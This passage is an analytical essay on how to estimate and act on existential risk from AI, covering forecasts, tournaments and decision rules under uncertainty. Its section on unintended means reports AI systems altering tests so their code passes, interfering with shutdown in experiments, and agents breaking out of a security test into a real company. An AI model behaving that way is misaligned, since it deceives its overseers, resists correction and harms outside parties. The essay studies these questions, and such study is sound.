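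In 2016, Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that somebody can revive them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of estimates split into steps, and whether they had been useful, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

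One reader then made a more specific criticism. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody would develop a way to revive people. Kaufman could respond by changing a particular number. Someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, added that its best forecasters split questions into steps all the time.

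For AI, the steps show where people part ways. Carlsmith, Lifland and Soares all gave figures for the same six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
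| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

Lifland's estimate is six times Carlsmith's, although they give the same estimates for when APS systems will be possible and how bad it would be to lose power to them. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a disaster would grow into a takeover. The same two premises account for most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares warned that he was using his own idea of a dangerous AI system, so some of their disagreement may belong under a different premise.

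Soares and Carlsmith could then argue about why a trillion-dollar disaster might or might not become a takeover. Soares thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone, so people might never get a disaster of that size as a warning. If they did, he expected them to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the warning from the coronavirus. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought an AI system was very unlikely to be capable of exactly that much harm.

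The steps are also useful to people who don't want to multiply probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts its evidence under claims close to Carlsmith's premises, and adds one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training. A reader can accept the evidence that AI systems develop unintended goals but find the evidence that they seek power too weak.

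Critics can also misquote a published step, but readers can check it. In one online discussion, a critic dismissed Carlsmith's 5% because it supposedly gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A second participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category, and that Carlsmith's doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. The critic accepted the correction. The second participant still believed that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and put the premise at 90% or perhaps 95%. A third participant offered to bet on it, with spending of over $1 billion a year counting as a strong incentive. The incentives already existed by that test, but the second participant had meant something much larger.

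### When the steps are themselves uncertain

People are often unsure what probability to give a step. Alex Bates examined the effect of this uncertainty in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a philanthropic fund's essay contest. Bates asked 42 people for their probabilities on an adapted version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. But Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

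A smaller example shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose an argument has three steps, and the right probability for each is either 10% or 90%. Someone thinks the two values are equally likely and that the steps are independent.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

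The average risk is 12.5%, but in half of the cases the risk is below 1%. One or two low values are enough to make the product small, and it is large only if every value is high. A few high-risk cases therefore raise the average far above the typical case.

Bates reached 1.6% with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few very high risks than an ordinary average does. A critic objected that people should use the ordinary average when deciding how to act. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, and Bates's method gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, someone who takes many such bets will gain an average of about $5 per bet. Someone who relied on the 9% would expect to lose $11 per bet and refuse. According to the critic, the ordinary average of Bates's simulated results was 9.65%, six times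 the headline figure.

The criticism seems right for anyone who has to put a single number on the risk. Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of possible risks, which a single number doesn't show. If most of the danger comes from a minority of possible worlds, it might help a funder to find out early whether we live in one of them. Bates suggested starting with the chance that making AI safe turns out to be easy, because this would best distinguish the dangerous worlds from the others.

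The spread depends heavily on whether the steps are linked. In the example with three steps, suppose one hidden fact is equally likely to make all three probabilities 90% or all three 10%. The risk is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Soares would expect such links for AI, and Carlsmith suggested that general incompetence could be one. For example, a government that ignores the first warning about an AI system will probably handle the next one badly too.

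## What the forecasting record shows

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69% both refer to 2070, so nobody can score them for decades. But forecasters have answered many shorter-term questions about AI, and by late 2026 enough of these had resolved to show who was surprised and in which direction. Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning also has a record going back to 2008, but it is harder to score.

### The 2022 tournament

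The best-known forecasts of human extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups. One was made up of experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and the other of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon.

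Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid prizes for good explanations. It could not reward correct forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the prize. For the long-range questions, it therefore also asked participants to predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and gave better scores for closer predictions.

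The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
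| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 the ratio is 200, so the groups disagree partly about how soon the danger will come. But they still disagreed when the institute later asked them to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

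Despite this difference, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought AI safety was short of money compared with other causes.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They say this is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong, than if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and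 overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first of these findings could also arise if those people expect AI systems to do little harm until they become very capable.

Some participants had more ordinary explanations. In comments on the announcement, one recalled that a single forecast took him about 90 minutes and that he often waited more than a week for a teammate's response, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Another thought comment threads were the wrong place to settle such complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't typical of their professions, since 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously.

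The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the five AI experts who were best at it put the chance at 0.24%. This seems to favour the low estimates, but superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. Their better score therefore doesn't show that they are better at forecasting AI.

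### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the concerned experts.

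Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned participants whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that left the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

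| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The arguments caused little of even the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. The best question they found for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if one was found, and concerned participants would become less worried if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. On average, though,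 the answer would reduce the gap between typical members of the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

An example in the same report shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a revealing event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. Her figures satisfy Carlsmith's averaging rule, and Rosenberg and colleagues count the question of whether the event will happen as fairly informative. But even if it happens, her estimate will still be far below that of someone who started at 25%.

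Faster progress in AI abilities or a visible effect on the economy, both constantly debated, would have changed the participants' views less. The concerned group mostly asked how AI safety research would go, while the sceptics asked about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

The sceptics and the concerned agreed more about the distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned gave 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

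These dates came from two different starting points. The sceptics took an outside view, assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned reasoned that many large mammals died out when humans arrived on most continents, and expected something similar when a more intelligent kind of being appeared. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. It isn't surprising that eight weeks didn't settle which of these approaches suits the problem, since nobody can settle that even by 2030.

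The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their views don't show what experts in general believe. But the results make it harder to maintain that the two sides disagree only because they haven't listened to each other. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way may be sensible, since they would probably need a good reason to change their minds, but it could also keep each group's views from changing.

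### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
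| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results weren't independent, because they all depended on the same general improvement in AI systems. If they had been independent, the likelihood ratio favouring the experts' figures over the superforecasters' would be about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

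The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

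Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend.

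The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose extinction forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried about AI than the least accurate quarter. The scores included questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so a person could be right about AI and still rank low. One commenter on the tournament noticed that a few forecasting groups with outstanding records, including Samotsvety, were more worried than the average superforecaster, but admitted that these were only a handful of cases and that the groups' social ties could explain the difference.

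### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

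A reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. The four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could already solve. The experts were clearly too cautious, but each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so this result can't show by how much.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also soon looked too low. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and the 80% horizon is the length at which an AI system succeeds four times out of five. The best system had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed,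 METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

Such results seem to change people's views. In 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The scale measures importance, not danger, so this doesn't show that the two groups' estimates of extinction risk are converging.

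Forecasters were also slow to see how soon AI would rival them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports the panel's predictions about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI and superforecasters were probably level.

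Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. But a separate contest with live opponents gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, a lead that could easily be luck. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

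*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts he consulted saw nothing strange in this. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and since AI abilities tend to rise together, several years of misses may reflect a single mistake. Others suspected that AI is an unusual subject. Forecasters normally do best by starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, while people who reason from one big idea normally do badly. But in AI, the idea that more computing power reliably produces better systems may have predicted progress better than past frequencies did.

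This is the best evidence in the record for reasoning from patterns. But the pattern is how AI abilities grow with computing power, and people could measure that on smaller systems before relying on it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what a capable system will do with its abilities, and a person could have predicted every benchmark result correctly without learning whether that claim is true.

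### Forecasts that moved later

Some people erred in the other direction. In 2025 researchers at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost anything people can. All three moved their dates later during 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again, and in August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported another slight shift earlier.

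The event is still in the future and the first date may turn out closer than the revised one, so the revision doesn't mean the first forecast failed. It does show that these forecasters didn't simply become more alarmed with each update. Their model relies heavily on METR's time horizons, so a year of slow or fast growth in that one measurement can shift their dates.

### What Yudkowsky expected in 2008

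Yudkowsky's record begins with his focus on self-improving AI in the debate with Hanson. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, came first.

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the mistake to looking for the strongest argument against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress. The strongest he had was self-improvement, so he missed the possibility that Hanson's reasons could fail sooner and in a duller way. He said that using ten thousand specialised chips on a problem and making real progress was not a familiar idea at the time. He also thought he had paid too much attention to an audience that agreed with Hanson, and too little to how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction.

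Yudkowsky compared his error to that of a founder who worries about serving a million users when her company will fail because it can't hire programmers. Her ideas may be sound, but she never reaches the stage where they apply. He said he had always meant his argument about self-improvement to describe how AI would go far beyond human ability, not how it would reach human ability.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the possibility of surprises should weaken confidence in arguments about AI risk. Ngo thought that real-world complications predictably push away from whatever tidy idea someone is relying on. If someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, he argued, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding the danger, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He thought the same might apply to Yudkowsky's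 present argument about how capable agents pursue their goals. Yudkowsky replied that another surprise was quite possible, but that expecting one that saves everyone was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. When Ngo pressed him, he put the chance of such a rescue below 10%, mostly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a surprise, and said he probably wouldn't publish an exact figure if he had one.

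Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting AI to advance faster than Hanson's arguments suggested, though this is his own summary of the debate. But he was wrong about what would come first. Someone who used his argument to prepare for AI would have watched for programs that rewrite themselves, and had little reason to watch how many chips companies were buying. It is still unclear whether AI will improve itself rapidly once it is capable enough. Some experts expect it to, which is why the institute asked its panel about AI's role in AI research.

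Superforecasters made a comparable mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad, but they gave a probability, 2.3%, which receives a definite penalty under any scoring rule. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave no probability that self-improvement would come first, so readers still argue about whether he was badly wrong or mostly right. He said that if he is wrong about other things, he could well be wrong in similar ways.

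### Unintended means

Pattern-based reasoning has had a clearer success with a different prediction. Bostrom described instrumental convergence in 2012, years before AI systems could write useful software. People who accepted the idea expected capable agents to pursue their goals in ways their makers hadn't intended, including getting around restrictions and avoiding shutdown.

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems did several things nobody had asked them to do. Some, when asked to fix a program, altered the tests meant to check it. In experiments, some interfered with attempts to switch them off. In 2026, agents that were supposed to stay inside a security test broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

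A sceptic can accept all of these reports and draw a weaker conclusion. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good scores, so it isn't surprising that some systems learn to get the score without doing the work. Programs that play video games were exploiting bugs long before today's chatbots existed. A system that edits a test has taken a shortcut in its current task, and needn't have any longer-term plans. Experimenters also often design situations to bring out bad behaviour, for example by giving a system conflicting instructions.

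The number of incidents also means little without the number of attempts. If an AI system misbehaves in one run out of ten thousand, a company that runs it ten million times will see a thousand incidents. The rate would matter more, as would whether it falls as developers work on the problem or rises as systems become more capable.

The break-in is harder to explain as an ordinary shortcut, because the agents gained access to something outside their task. It is strong evidence against the view that AI systems would keep to what their makers intended. But it is much weaker evidence about whether developers can correct the fault, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics mainly disagree about. Incidents like these would probably have happened by now whether the world was heading for catastrophe or companies were gradually fixing such faults.

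The participants in the 2023 collaboration came closer to making the advance predictions Ngo had wanted. The sceptics said they found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. They also estimated how much their views would change, and most didn't expect them to change very much.

### Decades ahead

Forecasting skill is real, but researchers have measured it over short periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The end of the century is about ninety times as far away as 300 days.

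Hardly anyone has tested forecasts over decades, because researchers don't want to wait that long. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one encouraging exception, a study of 25-year forecasts. An ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI forecaster, then ask it about decades whose outcome researchers already knew. That might show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. But the experiment still wouldn't include a case of human extinction, and as the calculation about forecasters who say 1% and 0.1% showed, even a long run without disaster gives little evidence of which small probability was right.

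The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The results will be more relevant than those so far, because they will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from people who don't. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Wording also limits the record, even when forecasts are numerical. In its first report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute seemed to say that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. Their average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected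 a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, could have given nearly the same answer. The institute corrected the report.

Claims about patterns are usually even harder to test. "Capable agents will use unintended means" gives no date, no rate and no definition of "capable", so an incident can support it but a year without incidents can't refute it. The 2023 question about METR is easier to test because it names the abilities, the kind of group that will look for them and the deadline. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence could still assign a low probability to such a finding by the deadline, because the pattern doesn't include a date. The concerned participants accepted the test anyway, and said they would be less worried if there were no such finding by 2030.

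## How to act when the dynamics are poorly understood

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, but governments and AI companies have to make decisions before then. Economists have worried for a century about how to choose when nobody can find the odds by counting past cases.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probabilities into those people can calculate, those they can get by counting past cases, and those that rest on judgement, which he called estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted them in much the same way a century later. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can work out some of the costs, but his situation is too unusual for a table of past cases to be much use. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

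An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, can expect about ten fires and set its prices to cover them. The manufacturer can't spread his risk over thousands of similar factories, and humanity can't spread the risk from superintelligence over thousands of planets.

Knight accepted that people act on probabilities they can't measure. He observed that a manufacturer estimates his chances, judges how far to trust the estimate, and bases his decision on both. Other people can judge the estimate by how often he has been right before, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments do. Knight also thought that nothing is completely unique, so his two kinds of uncertainty, measurable and unmeasurable, differ only in degree.

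### A set of probabilities

Someone who doesn't trust any single number can hold an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for an AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, she believes that a catastrophe is less likely than not, but has no view on whether its probability is above 5%.

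The main argument for holding a set of probabilities is that the evidence may not single out one number. Suppose a woman has watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads. She has never seen the coin she is handed next, and knows that it may be heavily biased. If she is a Bayesian with no reason to favour either side, she would give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although she knows much more about the first. With sets, she can assign 0.5 to the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the second. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that declining to name a number could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one.

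A Bayesian can reply that she already represents the difference, because her two credences respond differently to new evidence. If she starts out thinking every possible bias of the unfamiliar coin is equally likely, one toss that lands heads raises her credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. The same result raises her credence for the familiar coin to only 50.5%. Many people prefer to bet on the familiar coin, but this difference doesn't give her a reason to.

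Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Nobody who gave each colour one probability and maximised expected value would make both choices, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. People who make both seem to be avoiding bets whose chances they don't know. Their caution no longer looks like a mistake if blue is given a set of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3, instead of a single one.

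The main argument against sets is that they can leave choices undetermined, or lead to choices that make no sense together. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on the unfamiliar coin, offered one after the other:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

For someone whose credence in heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15. She may reasonably refuse A and, a minute later, reasonably refuse B, but she has then turned down a certain $5. A person with a single credence will always want at least one of the bets, because A has a positive expected value if heads is less than 60% likely, and B has one if heads is more than 40% likely.

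Elga concluded that credences should be sharp. Other philosophers then pointed out that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this, although the rule they favour has odd results elsewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A government could make a mistake similar to refusing both bets if it considered two safety measures at separate meetings and rejected each as unproven, when together they would help however AI develops.

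Using a set of probabilities also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Someone whose range for a claim runs from 0 to 1 will still have that range after any ordinary evidence, because it always includes probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely changes them. A narrower range does move. If the range for catastrophe is 0.1% to 20%, evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't shifts the range to about 1% to 71%. But the odds at its two ends still differ by a factor of 250. To bring the ends closer together, people have to find reasons to drop some of the probabilities.

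### One decision, worked through

People don't always need to narrow the range before they act. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the probability p of a loss L. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL, but somebody has to pay C. The measure therefore pays for itself when rpL is greater than C, or:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a government estimates the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, and its advisers will say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 20%. (These figures are invented, and anyone who counts future generations would estimate a much larger loss.)

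The first proposal is a programme of outside testing that costs $1 billion and removes 5% of the probability. The threshold is $1 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.02%. Even the adviser with the lowest estimate puts the risk at 0.1%, five times the threshold, so the government can approve the programme without deciding which adviser is right.

The second proposal, a long pause in AI development, costs $1 trillion and removes 40% of the probability. Its threshold is 2.5%, and the advisers now disagree.

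| | If p is 0.1% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $0.04 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Cost of the pause | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Net result | −$0.96 trillion | +$7 trillion |

To maximise expected value, the government first has to turn the range into one number. If it treats every value between 0.1% and 20% as equally likely, the average is about 10% and it should pause. If it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is 3.8% and pausing still has the higher expected value, though by much less. If it gives the lowest figure a 90% chance of being right and the highest a 10% chance, the average is 2.1% and it shouldn't pause. The government can't determine from the advisers' range which of these weightings to use.

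Under a worst-case rule, the government judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range, so whoever supplies the highest estimate determines the decision. At 20%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $20 trillion. Pausing has an expected loss of $12 trillion and costs another $1 trillion, so the government pauses. It would pay up to $8 trillion for the pause, and it would make the same choice if the low estimates were a thousand times lower.

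A cruder worst-case rule ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcome of each choice. The pause doesn't remove all the danger, so the worst outcome is a catastrophe either way. If the government paused, it would lose $101 trillion instead of $100 trillion because it would also have paid for the pause, so under this rule it shouldn't pause. Someone who recommends planning for the worst has to explain which rule they mean.

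Robustness rules favour options that do well across the whole range of probabilities. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes one called maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. Every adviser would prefer the testing programme to doing nothing. They would disagree about whether the pause is better than doing nothing, so in a choice between those two, the rule permits either.

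The government can look for a third option instead. Suppose it could limit what AI systems may do without human approval, at a cost of $20 billion, and remove 25% of the probability. The threshold is 0.08%, so this measure is worth its cost at every value in the range. With the limits in place, the pause would remove only a further 15% for another $980 billion, which raises its threshold from 2.5% to 6.5%. A person who puts the risk at 4% should support the pause if the only alternative is doing nothing, but oppose it if the limits are available.

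These calculations assume that r is known, but people may disagree about it as much as about p. If a pause drove development into secret laboratories and removed only 4% of the probability, its threshold would be 25%, and every adviser would reject it. The philosopher Bradley defended sets of probabilities in his doctoral thesis, then tried to apply them to climate policy. He called his conclusions largely negative because deciding under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult. With these rules, we can at least tell which decisions depend on the disputed number.

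### Forecasts for each policy

Harms objects to a single probability of catastrophe that covers both racing and proceeding carefully. The same objection applies to other policies, because a government choosing between them needs a separate probability for each.

Suppose two advisers both put the risk at 10%. The first thinks it is 10% whether or not the government licenses AI developers. The second thinks it is 18% without licences and 2% with them, and that the government is equally likely to require them or not. Only the second has given a reason to introduce licences. A third adviser puts the risk at 40% without licences and 39% with them. She is the most worried of the three, but her figures give much less reason to introduce licences than the second adviser's do.

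In the 2023 forum discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a commenter called conditional predictions the correct way to inform policy, because different policies have different results. The commenter was also more confident in them than in an overall forecast, which requires guessing what governments will do. Giving a separate p(doom) for each policy also answers the complaint that p(doom) makes people fatalistic, since it shows what their choice might change.

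Conditional forecasts can mislead when the adoption of a policy is itself a sign of trouble. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous, that governments will pause development only if it does, and that a pause would halve the risk in either case.

| | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI is visibly dangerous | 40% | 20% |
| AI seems under control | 4% | 2% |

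Suppose pauses happen only when AI is dangerous, and a forecaster correctly puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% given a pause and 4% given no pause. A minister who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that pausing makes catastrophe five times as likely. He should instead ask what would happen if he ordered a pause now, knowing only what he knows today.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the government introduces licences, nobody will find out what would have happened without them. Researchers can partly solve this by asking about smaller events in several countries. For example, they could ask forecasters how many AI agents will break into outside computers next year in countries with a certain rule and in countries without it, though the countries will differ in other ways too.

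### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

A forecaster needs some idea of how the harm comes about to say how a policy changes the risk. Another commenter in the same discussion compared the situation to flying an airliner that has lost all its controls except the throttle. Without a theory of how the throttle affects the flight path, the pilot can't predict where the plane will come down, but he can predict that it will, and that few of the possible places are good. Someone asked in reply how the commenter knew that we were in an airliner rather than a ship, which just floats harmlessly when nobody can steer it.

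The reply is fair, because the analogy assumes the danger. But the airliner also shows that a little knowledge of mechanism can help a crew work out how to steer, which even an accurate probability of crashing can't do. In 1989 the crew of a DC-10 lost their flight controls over Iowa and found that they could partly steer by giving one engine more thrust than the other. They crashed on the runway at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

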